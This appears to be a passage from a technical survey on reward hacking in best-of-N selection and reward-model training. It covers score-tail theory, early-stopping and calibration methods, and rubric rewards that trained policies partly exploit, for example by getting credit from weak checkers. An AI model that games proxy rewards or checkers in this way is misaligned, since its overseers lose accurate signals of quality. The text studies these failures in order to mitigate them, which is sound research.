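A developer could enforce the ceiling by subtracting the trained reward model's base level from every score, then clipping any result above log N to log N. The target is the logarithm of p⁺/p⁻, and this ratio averages 1 over the base distribution, so the base level is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over ordinary draws. For N = 16, about 700 draws per prompt would estimate that average to within about 0.1. Clipping changes nothing if the model has learned the target exactly.

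With clipping, KL-penalized training can make a response at most m = 1 + (N − 1)/β times as likely, the same limit as best-of-m selection, provided the reward model doesn't underrate responses. The largest possible weight is N^(1/β), and the normalizing constant is N^(1/β)/m for the exact target and at least that large for a reward model that meets this condition. With N = 16 and β = 0.1, m is 151, so a kind of response that the base model produces once in a million draws can appear at most once in about 6,600 after training. This bound follows from a short derivation, and nobody has tested it in training.

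The remaining danger is error that depends on quality. Responses with clipped scores tie with the best ones, so training can still make a flaw more common if it is frequent enough to begin with. If one response in 1,000 has a flaw that puts its score at the ceiling, the same training raises the share of flawed responses to about 13%.

Clipping also has a drawback when the latent reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its rewards were bounded. The best-of-N target already has this drawback because it is almost the same for all excellent responses.

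Rejecting the worst of a separate set of N draws gives a target with an exponential upper tail of scale N − 1. This tail is light enough that proxy reward cannot grow without limit as the KL divergence goes to zero. But each unit of divergence can still add about N − 1 units of proxy reward, or 15 for N = 16, so the penalized objective has no maximum when β is below N − 1.

Fixing the divergence restores an optimum but leaves the policy dependent on extremely rare responses. At a divergence of 4.0, the optimal policy for this target takes 10% of its responses from the top three in 10 million of the base distribution. Best-of-151 sampling, the optimum for the fresh-draw target at the same divergence, takes only about one response in 22,000 from that region. A preference dataset of ordinary size contains too few responses from that region to show whether the reward model ranks them correctly.

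## Correct and incorrect answers with different score tails

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems. The latent reward on such a problem has only two values, right and wrong, so comparing the scores of right and wrong answers directly reveals the reward model's errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada) treats best-of-m selection on these problems as a contest between correct and wrong answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, about mp of the m answers are correct. Selection succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

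### Three limits and four patterns

Extreme value theory gives each of the two maxima a location b and a scale a. Let Z_c and Z_w be the rescaled maxima of the correct and the wrong answers. The correct side wins if b_c + a_c Z_c exceeds b_w + a_w Z_w, which is the same as

(a_c/a_w) · Z_c − Z_w > −(b_c − b_w)/a_w

As m grows, Z_c and Z_w settle into fixed distributions. Suppose the ratio a_c/a_w also settles at some positive number. The location gap on the right then decides the outcome:

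- If (b_c − b_w)/a_w goes to plus infinity, accuracy tends to 1.
- If it goes to minus infinity, accuracy tends to 0.
- If it stays finite, accuracy tends to a value in between.

When a_c/a_w grows without limit, the same reasoning applies with the gap measured in units of a_c.

For normal scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the leading terms of the gap are

2(σ_c/σ_w − 1) · log m + [(μ_c − μ_w)/σ_w] · √(2 log m)

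The first term grows faster, so as N increases, the highest score eventually comes from the group with the wider spread, whatever the means. The means determine which group that is only if the spreads are equal. If the means are equal too, the scores carry no information about correctness, and accuracy stays at p.

Yano and colleagues expect accuracy to rarely tend to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because with normal scores this happens only when correct and wrong answers have identical score distributions. With power-law scores, however, the two tails only have to have the same exponent. For example, if half of all answers are correct, and the score tails are t^(−3) for correct answers and 8t^(−3) for wrong ones, accuracy tends to 1/9 as N grows.

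A simpler formula gives the same limits without extreme value theory. Let g(u) be the chance that an answer at quantile u of the proxy reward is correct. For continuous scores, the accuracy of best-of-m selection is exactly

∫ g(u) · m · u^(m−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

As m grows, all the weight moves towards u = 1, so the limit is the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores.

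The start of the curve depends instead on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. If this happens with probability q, and a single draw is correct with probability p, going from one draw to two changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). Combining the direction of this change with the limit for large N gives four patterns.

| Second draw | Limit | Accuracy as m grows |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1 | Rises |
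| Helps | 0 | Rises, then falls |
| Hurts | 1 | Falls, then recovers |
| Hurts | 0 | Falls |

When the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed, these are the only possible patterns, because the log odds that an answer is correct are a quadratic function of its score and so change direction at most once. Other score distributions can produce more changes of direction.

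Even when accuracy tends to 1, it converges slowly. If the correct side has the wider spread, its best score lies near σ_c√(2 log m). Any given wrong answer exceeds that score with probability about m^(−(σ_c/σ_w)²), and there are on the order of m wrong answers, so the error rate falls roughly like m^(1 − (σ_c/σ_w)²). For a spread ratio of 1.2, halving the error takes nearly five times as many draws. By comparison, a perfect checker fails only if every answer is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^m. The Gumbel approximation gives a decay exponent of 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1) instead of (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1, which is close for a ratio of 1.2 (0.40 against 0.44) but not for a ratio of 2 (2 against 3). Yano and colleagues derive both versions and attribute the difference to the slow convergence of normal maxima.

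### The turning point for normal scores

Reward hacking in this model requires correct answers to have a higher mean score and wrong answers to have a wider spread of scores. Neither distribution needs a heavy tail. This result is a two-level case of the theorem by Gui and colleagues that selection ends up choosing answers from the quality level where scores vary most.

To estimate where accuracy turns, Yano and colleagues set the leading approximations of the two maxima equal:

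μ_c + σ_c√(2 log m) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log m)

Solving for m gives

m = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1, this is about 23 draws when the spreads differ by 0.4 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

The formula gives the m at which the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one. The paper says that this need not be the m with the highest accuracy, and the two can be far apart. The next table shows the true accuracy, computed by numerical integration, for σ_c = 1, a mean gap of 1 and p = 0.5.

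| σ_w | Turning point by formula | Actual best m | Accuracy at best m | Accuracy at formula's m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 23 | 7 | 67% | 65% |
| 1.25 | 2,981 | 30 | 74% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the number of draws at which accuracy peaks. Accuracy starts to fall as soon as another draw is more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse, which happens well before the average maximum scores of correct and wrong answers become equal. The formula also underestimates the number of draws at which those averages become equal, because √(2 log m) overstates normal maxima. They become equal at about 200 draws with σ_w = 1.4 and at about 40,000 with σ_w = 1.25.

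Accuracy declines slowly past the peak. With σ_w = 1.4, it is 56% at 100 draws, falls back to the single-draw level of 50% at about 235 and is 37.5% at 1,000. Yano and colleagues report that the formula closely matched the best m in their simulations with normal scores. The two cases in the table show that it does not always do so.

### Scores on 2,878 sets of answers

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the 2,878 sets of 10,000 answers mentioned earlier, which they took from an existing collection. The problems come from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Six public reward models scored the answers: four from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one called RAMO.

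They report average means and variances for six reward models on three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean in 89% of cases, and in 71% they also had the smaller variance. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy on that 71% would fall to zero as N grows.

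Average accuracy did not fall within the range tested. With Skywork's 8B Qwen model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. One explanation is that many turning points lie beyond that range. The formula for the turning point is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. Applied to the reported averages, it gives turning points from 4 draws, for RAMO on Llama-3-8B's answers to MATH problems, to over a million, for Skywork's Llama-based model on the same answers.

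Another explanation is that the scores are not normal. Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems and checked each fit with the Anderson-Darling test, which measures how far a sample departs from a fitted distribution. With Skywork's 8B Qwen model, the scores of correct answers passed as normal for 41% of problems, and those of wrong answers for 9%. A skewed normal distribution passed for 56% and 41%, respectively. Scores from Skywork's Llama-based model were closer to normal, with those of wrong answers passing for 45% of problems.

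Skewness matters because variance counts low scores as much as high ones. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the scores that most of the reward models gave to wrong answers had a skewness of about −1, so they spread mainly downwards. A larger variance among wrong answers may then come from very bad answers, whose scores are too low to affect the maximum. Comparing variances can therefore predict reward hacking even when the upper tails would not produce it.

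The results at the largest m also depend on few answers. At m = 8,192, the highest-scoring answer in a pool of 10,000 is chosen in more than half of the simulated selections, so accuracy on each problem depends heavily on whether that answer is correct.

### Stopping when the low group spreads wider

At inference time nobody knows which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues infer the two groups from the scores. After at least 32 draws, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions and treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. They stop sampling if the other component has the wider spread and the number of draws has reached the formula's turning point.

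With a budget of 8,192 draws, the rule reduced compute by 21% to 32% for the four reward models with tabulated results and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. For Skywork's 8B Qwen model, accuracy was 39.4% with the rule and 39.5% without it.

The rule helped more on problems where reward hacking occurred, though it prevented only part of the drop in accuracy. With the Allen Institute's reward model, accuracy on those problems fell from 19.0% at 32 draws to 5.7% at 8,192 draws without the rule, and to 11.6% with it. The rule may have fallen short partly because the formula tends to put the turning point too late. Since the fitted mixture gives both means, both spreads and p, a developer could instead compute the predicted accuracy for every m and stop at the m where it is highest.

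A more basic problem is that the two fitted components may not correspond to correct and wrong answers. They could be long and short answers, or two common solution methods. A single group with negatively skewed scores would typically also produce a narrow high component and a wide low one, which is the signal for stopping. Using the true labels, Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. In 1.4% of cases, wrong answers had the higher mean and correct answers had the wider spread, which would make stopping harmful. The assumption about means is therefore usually right, but these checks do not test whether the fitted components match the labels.

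### The gap that best-of-N training creates

The tail contest also bears on rewards learned from the best of N. Suppose a judge that recognizes correct answers picks one at random from those among N draws, or picks a random wrong answer if there are none. The rejected response is an independent draw. All correct answers then share one target reward, and all wrong answers share another. From the log ratio p⁺/p⁻, the gap between the two is

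log { [1 − (1 − p)^N] / [p · (1 − p)^(N−1)] }

If 10% of answers are correct, the mean gap between correct and incorrect answers is 1.6 for N = 4, 3.7 for N = 16 and 8.9 for N = 64. Any spread within either group is error. If that error stayed the same size, a larger N would widen the gap and postpone the decline.

The benefit shrinks on hard problems, where a developer would most want to draw many answers. As p approaches zero, the gap approaches log N, which is also the general upper limit on the target. With N = 16 and one correct answer in 1,000, the gap is 2.8. The formula is derived from the target, and no experiment has yet measured how the spreads of correct and wrong answers change with N.

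### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues also adjust selection to each prompt's scores, but they change the selection rule, and not the number of draws. They assume that the share of responses whose rescaled proxy reward r lies within u of the maximum, 1, is

u^(1/κ)

In their usage, a tail is heavy when κ is large. With κ = 4, half of the responses score above 0.94. With κ = 0.1, only 1% score above 0.37. Since these scores are bounded, both cases belong to the Weibull domain.

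Best-of-Tails draws m responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to

[1 + (a − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(a−1))

λ sets how strongly selection favours high scores, and a ranges from 1 to 2. At a = 1 the weight is exp(r/λ), as in KL-penalized training. At a = 2 it is 1 + r/λ, which corresponds to a penalty on χ² divergence, the average squared probability ratio minus one. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, and 1.8 times under the linear rule.

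The method estimates κ from the K highest scores, with K equal to about √m. The estimate is the average, over those K responses, of

log[(1 − r_next)/(1 − r_i)]

where r_next is the highest score outside the top K. It then sets a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), with κ₀ in the main experiments equal to the median estimate across prompts. Prompts with many responses near the top get the cautious linear rule, and prompts with few get the exponential one.

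Hsu and colleagues justify this with an upper bound on regret, the shortfall in latent reward. The bound contains the reward model's root mean squared error ε multiplied by a distortion factor that rises as selection concentrates on fewer responses. For large κ and λ = 0.1, their approximation adds 25/κ to this factor under the exponential rule but only 0.21/κ under the linear one. The figure of 25 is very loose. It comes from replacing 1 − exp(−u/λ) by u/λ, although u/λ reaches 10. Without that step, the addition is

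(1/κ) · ∫ (1 − exp(−u/λ))² / (2u) du, for u from 0 to 1

which is 1.1/κ. The exponential rule also raises the average proxy reward about twice as much, by 0.90/κ compared with 0.45/κ. With the exact figure, the linear rule has the better bound only if ε exceeds about 0.5, on a scale whose full range is 1. For smaller λ this threshold is lower, but it falls slowly, to about 0.25 at λ = 0.01.

The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Hsu and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-m selection and exponential weighting often improved accuracy at first and later reduced it. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and did not decline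 later. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, where another reward model stood in for the latent reward.

The tail estimate is noisy for small samples. Its relative standard error is about 1/√K, or 35% at m = 64. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples smaller than 50 and about scores with several peaks. For rewards learned from best-vs-independent pairs, the exact target always has positive density at its ceiling, so κ would be 1 on every prompt, whatever the tail of the latent reward. The estimate would then give no reason to treat prompts differently.

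### Calibrating with true rewards

Yano and colleagues assume that the high-scoring group is correct, while Hsu and colleagues assume that crowding near the maximum is dangerous. The scores alone can't confirm either assumption. Two reward models could produce identical score distributions even if one gave its highest scores to correct answers and the other to wrong ones, and any rule that uses only scores would treat them alike.

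HedgeTune, the method proposed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by using a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards may come from a checker, a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to quantiles u and records the true reward r*(u) at each. Differentiating m·u^(m−1) with respect to m shows that at the best m

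∫ r*(u) · (1 + m log u) · u^(m−1) du = 0

The program solves this equation numerically and rounds the answer.

The same approach works for exponential weighting, where the condition is easier to interpret. The average true reward changes with selection strength at a rate equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward among the selected responses. Stronger selection therefore helps only while the two rewards are positively correlated in that group, even if they are strongly correlated among ordinary responses.

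Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, who developed HedgeTune, also propose drawing n responses, where n is one plus a Poisson variable, and returning the response with the highest score. When rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the minimum needed for the same average proxy reward. The method therefore approximates KL-penalized training without training a new policy for every β.

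They state a theorem, false as written, that for any bounded true reward, the curve of average true reward against m has at most one turning point. Suppose the share of correct answers is 20% in the lower half of proxy ranks, 80% from there to the 90th percentile, 20% up to the 99.9th and 90% above that. Accuracy is then 44% for one draw, 56% for three, 24% for 40 and 64% for 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with m. The conclusion holds under the single-peak condition of Gui and colleagues. Without that condition, solving for a zero slope may give a local minimum. A developer can check for this by plotting the whole curve, which needs no data beyond the calibration sample.

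The first experiment used 60,000 responses to one prompt. The true reward matched the proxy except among the top scorers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the top 5% were misranked this way and there were about 50 or more draws, random selection with well-chosen exponential weights gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-m selection.

In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, with or without 25% label noise, and then used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning kept the gold reward near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the gold reward from the start, it was best not to select at all.

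Calibration needs labelled responses from the region where the decline begins. On average, only one in 1,000 labelled responses falls above the 99.9th percentile, so a sample of that size provides little information about selection at m = 1,000 or beyond. Pooling prompts provides more responses but assigns every prompt the same m, even if their turning points differ as much as Yano and colleagues' data suggest.

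*From Curiosity to Caution* changes the scores but not m. It trains an additional model on typical responses and lowers the reward of any response on which that model makes large prediction errors. This penalty uses evidence from the text itself, so it could catch strange responses with high scores. It would be less useful against a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary correct one.

### Forecasting the maximum

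In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) use a related method to predict, from a small pilot sample, how far the top score will rise with more draws. They assume that scores above some threshold follow a normal curve, and they assume nothing about the rest of the distribution. In a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the top 10% of scores have mean μ + 1.755σ and standard deviation 0.411σ. Setting these equal to the mean and standard deviation of the pilot sample's top 10% gives μ and σ. The forecast for the best of m draws is then μ + σ·e_m, where e_m is the expected maximum of m standard normal draws.

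For example, if the top tenth has mean 6.0 and standard deviation 0.4, then σ is 0.97, μ is 4.29, and the forecast for the best of 1,000 is 7.4. Small errors in the tail estimates become larger errors in the forecast. A pilot of 100 responses has only ten scores in the top tenth, so the standard deviation of 0.4 could easily be off by 0.1, which would move the forecast by about 0.36. Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail is normal, the error shrinks like √(log m) divided by the square root of the pilot size.

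The data support fitting only the tail. For two sets of 5,000 scores on a competition mathematics problem, a normal curve had R² values of 0.985 and 0.971 when fitted to all the scores, and 0.996 and 0.999 when fitted to the top 20%. Fitting only the tail might improve the early-stopping rule, whose two-component fit depends on every score, but it would still require a way to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

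Li and colleagues use the forecasts to guide a search. The language model writes several 100-token openings, and the program samples a few completions of each, then puts most of the budget into the opening with the highest forecast. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1B Llama model with a budget of 1,000 reached a total top score of 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-m selection.

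These totals are proxy rewards, so the method does not predict accuracy. A wider spread of scores raises the forecast, so the search could favour openings that lead to high-scoring wrong answers if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of correct ones, as they do in most of the data of Yano and colleagues. Li and colleagues leave errors in the reward model to future work.

### Is best-of-m selection optimal?

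Theorists disagree about whether any rule improves on best-of-m selection. Huang, Block and colleagues argued in 2025 that one does. They measure success by average latent reward, and the error term in their bound for best-of-m grows as ε√m, where ε is the reward model's root mean squared error.

This growth reflects how much selection can magnify ε. If a policy multiplies each response's probability by w, the average absolute error over its responses is at most ε times the square root of the base average of w². For best-of-m selection, w is m·u^(m−1) and the average of w² is m²/(2m − 1), or about m/2, so the bound is about ε√(m/2). With ε = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the bound is 1.1, which is too large to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the linear rule, which comes from penalizing χ² divergence and so limits the average of w² directly.

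Sriraman and Block reach the opposite conclusion for win rates. They prove that, under weak conditions on the language model and the reward model, best-of-m selection with a well-chosen m achieves a high win rate with the best possible use of data and computation, and that earlier alternatives are suboptimal by this measure.

An example of the kind that Sriraman and Block analyse shows why the choice of performance measure matters. Suppose 90% of responses have reward 0, 9% have reward 0.9 and 1% have reward 1. With a χ² penalty of a certain strength, the linear rule returns a top response 19% of the time. If the middle reward is 0.999 instead of 0.9, that share falls to 10%, although the ranking is unchanged. Returning fewer top responses barely lowers average reward, because the two upper groups now have almost equal rewards, but a judge who reliably prefers the top group would notice the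 difference. Best-of-m selection depends only on the ranking, so it returns a top response equally often in both cases, 63% of the time for m = 100.

On checkable problems, this part of the disagreement disappears. If a selection rule has accuracy A and its opponent has accuracy q, and ties count as half a win, the win rate is

1/2 + (A − q)/2

The rule with the highest accuracy therefore also has the highest win rate. The remaining disagreement is about assumptions. The bound based on ε must hold even when the largest errors fall on exactly the responses that selection favours. Sriraman and Block's result applies to a well-chosen m, and they agree that best-of-m selection is still vulnerable to reward hacking when m is too large. They also propose a simple variant that provably removes the hacking and keeps the optimal win-rate guarantee.

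## Training the reward on comparisons between excellent responses

Most best-of-N pairs compare an excellent response with an ordinary one, and very few compare two excellent responses. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing excellent responses with each other. In their view, reward hacking comes mainly from errors in scoring the best responses, and a reward model that ranks those correctly can still work well even if it gets most of the others wrong.

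### How KL-penalized training weights errors

In the argument, the latent reward r* is a response's quantile under the base distribution, so it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is a function f of r* that may reorder responses but must keep the scores uniform. For example, f(r*) = 1 − r* reverses the ranking.

Let u be a response's proxy score. KL-penalized training multiplies the density at u by exp(u/β), so the policy's density over scores is

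w(u) = exp(u/β) / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

The KL divergence depends only on w and not on f, so at a given β all these proxies move the policy equally far from the base distribution. The win rate, which is the chance that a response from the policy beats one from the base distribution, does depend on f:

win rate = ∫ f⁻¹(u) · w(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quantile of a response that scores u. For β = 0.1, the weight w is 0.067 at the median score and 9.0 at the 99th percentile, so an error at the 99th percentile is weighted 134 times as heavily as an equal error at the median. 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores, and 0.7% come from the bottom half.

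The table gives win rates from this formula for a perfect proxy and three faulty ones.

| β | KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Top 10% in reverse order | Top half in reverse order | Top 10% correct, rest in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 80% | 63% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 92% | 55% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 92% | 52% | 97% |
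| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 91% | 51% | 99% |

Zhang and colleagues plot curves of this kind and report that a proxy ranking only the top 10% of responses correctly comes close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence. This matches the last column. With light optimization, however, the same proxy makes the policy slightly worse than the base model. A proxy that ranks the top 40% correctly gives a nearly optimal win rate, even if it ranks the rest in the worst possible order.

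They also describe a collapse in the win rate when the proxy misranks the top responses. The size of the drop depends on the share of responses misranked. If the proxy reverses the top share c, the policy ends up at true quantile 1 − c, so reversing the top 10% lowers the win rate only from a peak of about 92.5% to 90%. The win rate falls to 50% only if the proxy reverses half of all responses.

Win rates understate the loss from misranking the best responses when those responses are much better than the rest. With a normal latent reward and β = 0.01, a perfect proxy gives an average latent reward about 2.5σ above the mean, while a proxy that reverses the order of the top 10% gives 1.34σ. The corresponding win rates are much closer, at 99% and 91%.

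### When the proxy depends on more than quality

The assumption that the proxy depends only on the latent reward is unrealistic, because it means that two equally good responses always get the same score, regardless of their length, tone or formatting.

We may be able to drop this assumption by using Gui and colleagues' formula for best-of-m selection. The formula uses the average latent reward of all responses at proxy quantile u, which can replace f⁻¹(u) here. The KL divergence stays the same, and the weights are still exponential but apply to the proxy rank. The harmful errors therefore include giving poor responses high scores, as well as putting excellent responses in the wrong order.

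Suppose a reward model ranks the top 10% of responses perfectly, but gives the same range of high scores to an equal number of responses picked at random from the other 90%. As β falls, the win rate approaches 72.5% instead of 100%. Comparisons between excellent responses would not reveal this error, but best-of-N pairs could, because they compare excellent responses with ordinary ones.

Experiments partly support testing reward models on high-ranking responses, but not on those alone. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine. Accuracy on pairs of high-ranking and middling responses best predicted the result of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For best-of-m selection, pairs of middling and low-ranking responses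 were the most informative. The team attributes this difference to the stronger optimization in reinforcement learning.

Gui and colleagues give an example where the top scores were decisive. They had a reward model score answers to mathematics problems with and without the question. With the question, answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. Removing the question made the top 1% correct 3.1 points less often than average and reduced the best m from 64 to 4. Across their wider set of tasks, however, quality among the top-scoring answers predicted where a limit on m would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

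The exponential weights also depend on training reaching its optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient training in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. It proves that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable responses barely change the policy over a limited training time, even if the scores are very high. The longer the training, the rarer the responses must be for this to hold.

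They also prove that underrating mediocre responses can speed up training when the starting model produces them much more often than excellent ones, because training can otherwise get stuck on them. This is another reason to separate excellent responses from merely good ones. But when Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, none of their accuracy measures had a correlation above 0.4 with the increase in gold reward. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

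### Rubrics refined on pairs of strong responses

Excellent responses are rare in the base distribution, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models and use them to write a rubric for each prompt. The rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

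GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then revises it to distinguish between two responses. In the repeated version, the current rubric scores a pool of candidates, and the two highest-scoring ones become the next pair.

One medical question described a patient with a blood clot in a vein behind the eye. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro each earned 18 of 20 points on the initial rubric. The revised rubric also gave points for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one response mentioned this, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

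The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. The table gives win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 4.1% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| Imitating great responses | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
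| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Great pairs gave better results than good pairs in every column, and four pairs did better than one. The benefit of diversity is less certain. It added only 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and the general, LMArena and health tests had 1,000 prompts each, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

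In longer training on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics or with one pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with the full method declined much later, so better rubrics delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

The rubrics also agreed with the judge more often about pairs of strong responses, rising from 40.3% agreement with the initial rubrics to 49.2% with four great pairs. Ties counted as errors, so part of this increase may come from breaking ties. With diverse pairs, agreement was slightly lower at 47.9%, although the trained policy did slightly better.

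GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but a policy may also learn to produce whatever this one family of models rates highly. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, provides a partial check. HealthBench scores rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the full method.

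The experiment compares rubrics made from pairs of good responses with rubrics made from pairs of great ones, so it varies the level of quality but not the gap within a pair. None of the rubrics came from a great response paired with an ordinary one, so the experiment doesn't test whether close comparisons work better than best-of-N pairs.

### What rubrics leave out

Later tests found that rubrics only partly ignore irrelevant features of the responses, although Zhang and colleagues had said that rubrics ignore such features by design. In one such test, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) kept the better response concise and made the worse one longer or added formatting to it. The accuracy of rubric-based preferences generally fell, most sharply on chat and safety prompts. Using additional responses to write the rubrics reduced the problem.

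In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked rubric-trained models with three strong judges from different families. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical criteria during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A common error was to credit a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

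Even with the stronger checker, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Zhang and colleagues also used a judge without a rubric, and their win rates rose, but their starting model was much weaker relative to its task, which left more room for real improvement.

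### Ordinary reward models trained on excellent pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on Bradley-Terry reward models, using health prompts and GPT-4.1's preferences. Training on pairs of responses from the base model led to a policy with a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Training on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead led to a win rate of 22.4% and a score of 0.280. Combining both kinds of pair raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was 0.303, about the same as with base-model pairs alone.

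Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model learned surface features of Gemini's responses that impressed the judge without making the medical advice better. Other explanations are possible. A reward model that has seen only Gemini's responses must extrapolate to the weaker policy's responses, and the labels may be less reliable when both responses are excellent. The combined dataset was also twice as large. This is still the closest test of excellent pairs as training data for an ordinary reward model, and training on them alone did harm. Zhang and colleagues note that other developers have trained successful reward models on responses from other models, but with far more data.

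A developer could avoid the change of model by pairing the best of N draws with the second best, which requires no extra draws. With N = 16, both responses would be in the top 1% in about 670 of 61,000 pairs, compared with about 47 if the best were paired with a random one of the other 15. These figures follow from the binomial distribution.

The drawback of comparing excellent responses is label noise. A judge with normal errors that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly would put the top two responses in the right order only about five times in eight. *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound, reports similar reliability in a pilot study. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality, so the developers had people label all 9,146 of their hard pairs.

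Choosing the best of several text responses is also difficult for current reward models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the strongest model picked the preferred response out of four only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Rubrics helped a judge distinguish medical answers from nearly identical flawed versions in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), but the better answer still won less than 40% of the time.

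### Learning from small differences

DPO usually does poorly on pairs of responses with small reward gaps, but those responses can still be useful. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, then trained the model to imitate the preferred responses from the close pairs. This worked better than discarding the close pairs.

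*What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised win rates by 7 to 9 percentage points when the gap was roughly constant, while widening the gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses were fixed. Much of the benefit of excellent responses in DPO may therefore come from imitation. A reward model cannot benefit from imitation, so it has to learn from the difference between the two responses.

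Sometimes two excellent responses are equally good, so there is no real difference to learn. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One public reward model gave six correct names scores from −1.3 to −19.3 and a wrong name −18.8, above the lowest correct one. During training, a policy can exploit such score differences between equally good answers.

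One remedy is to merge scores that the reward model cannot reliably separate. This method runs the model several times with parts of its network randomly switched off, measures how much the scores vary, and uses that variation to group responses. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the original ones, and often much better.

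Whether to give excellent responses the same score or refine rubrics until they separate them depends on how accurate the finer ranking is. Suppose that a reward model correctly identifies the top 10% of responses. If it gives them all the same score, the win rate approaches 95% as β falls, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 10, or about 2.3. If it ranks them at random, the win rate has the same limit, but the divergence keeps growing. Ranking them in reverse lowers the limit to 90%, and ranking them correctly raises it to 100%.

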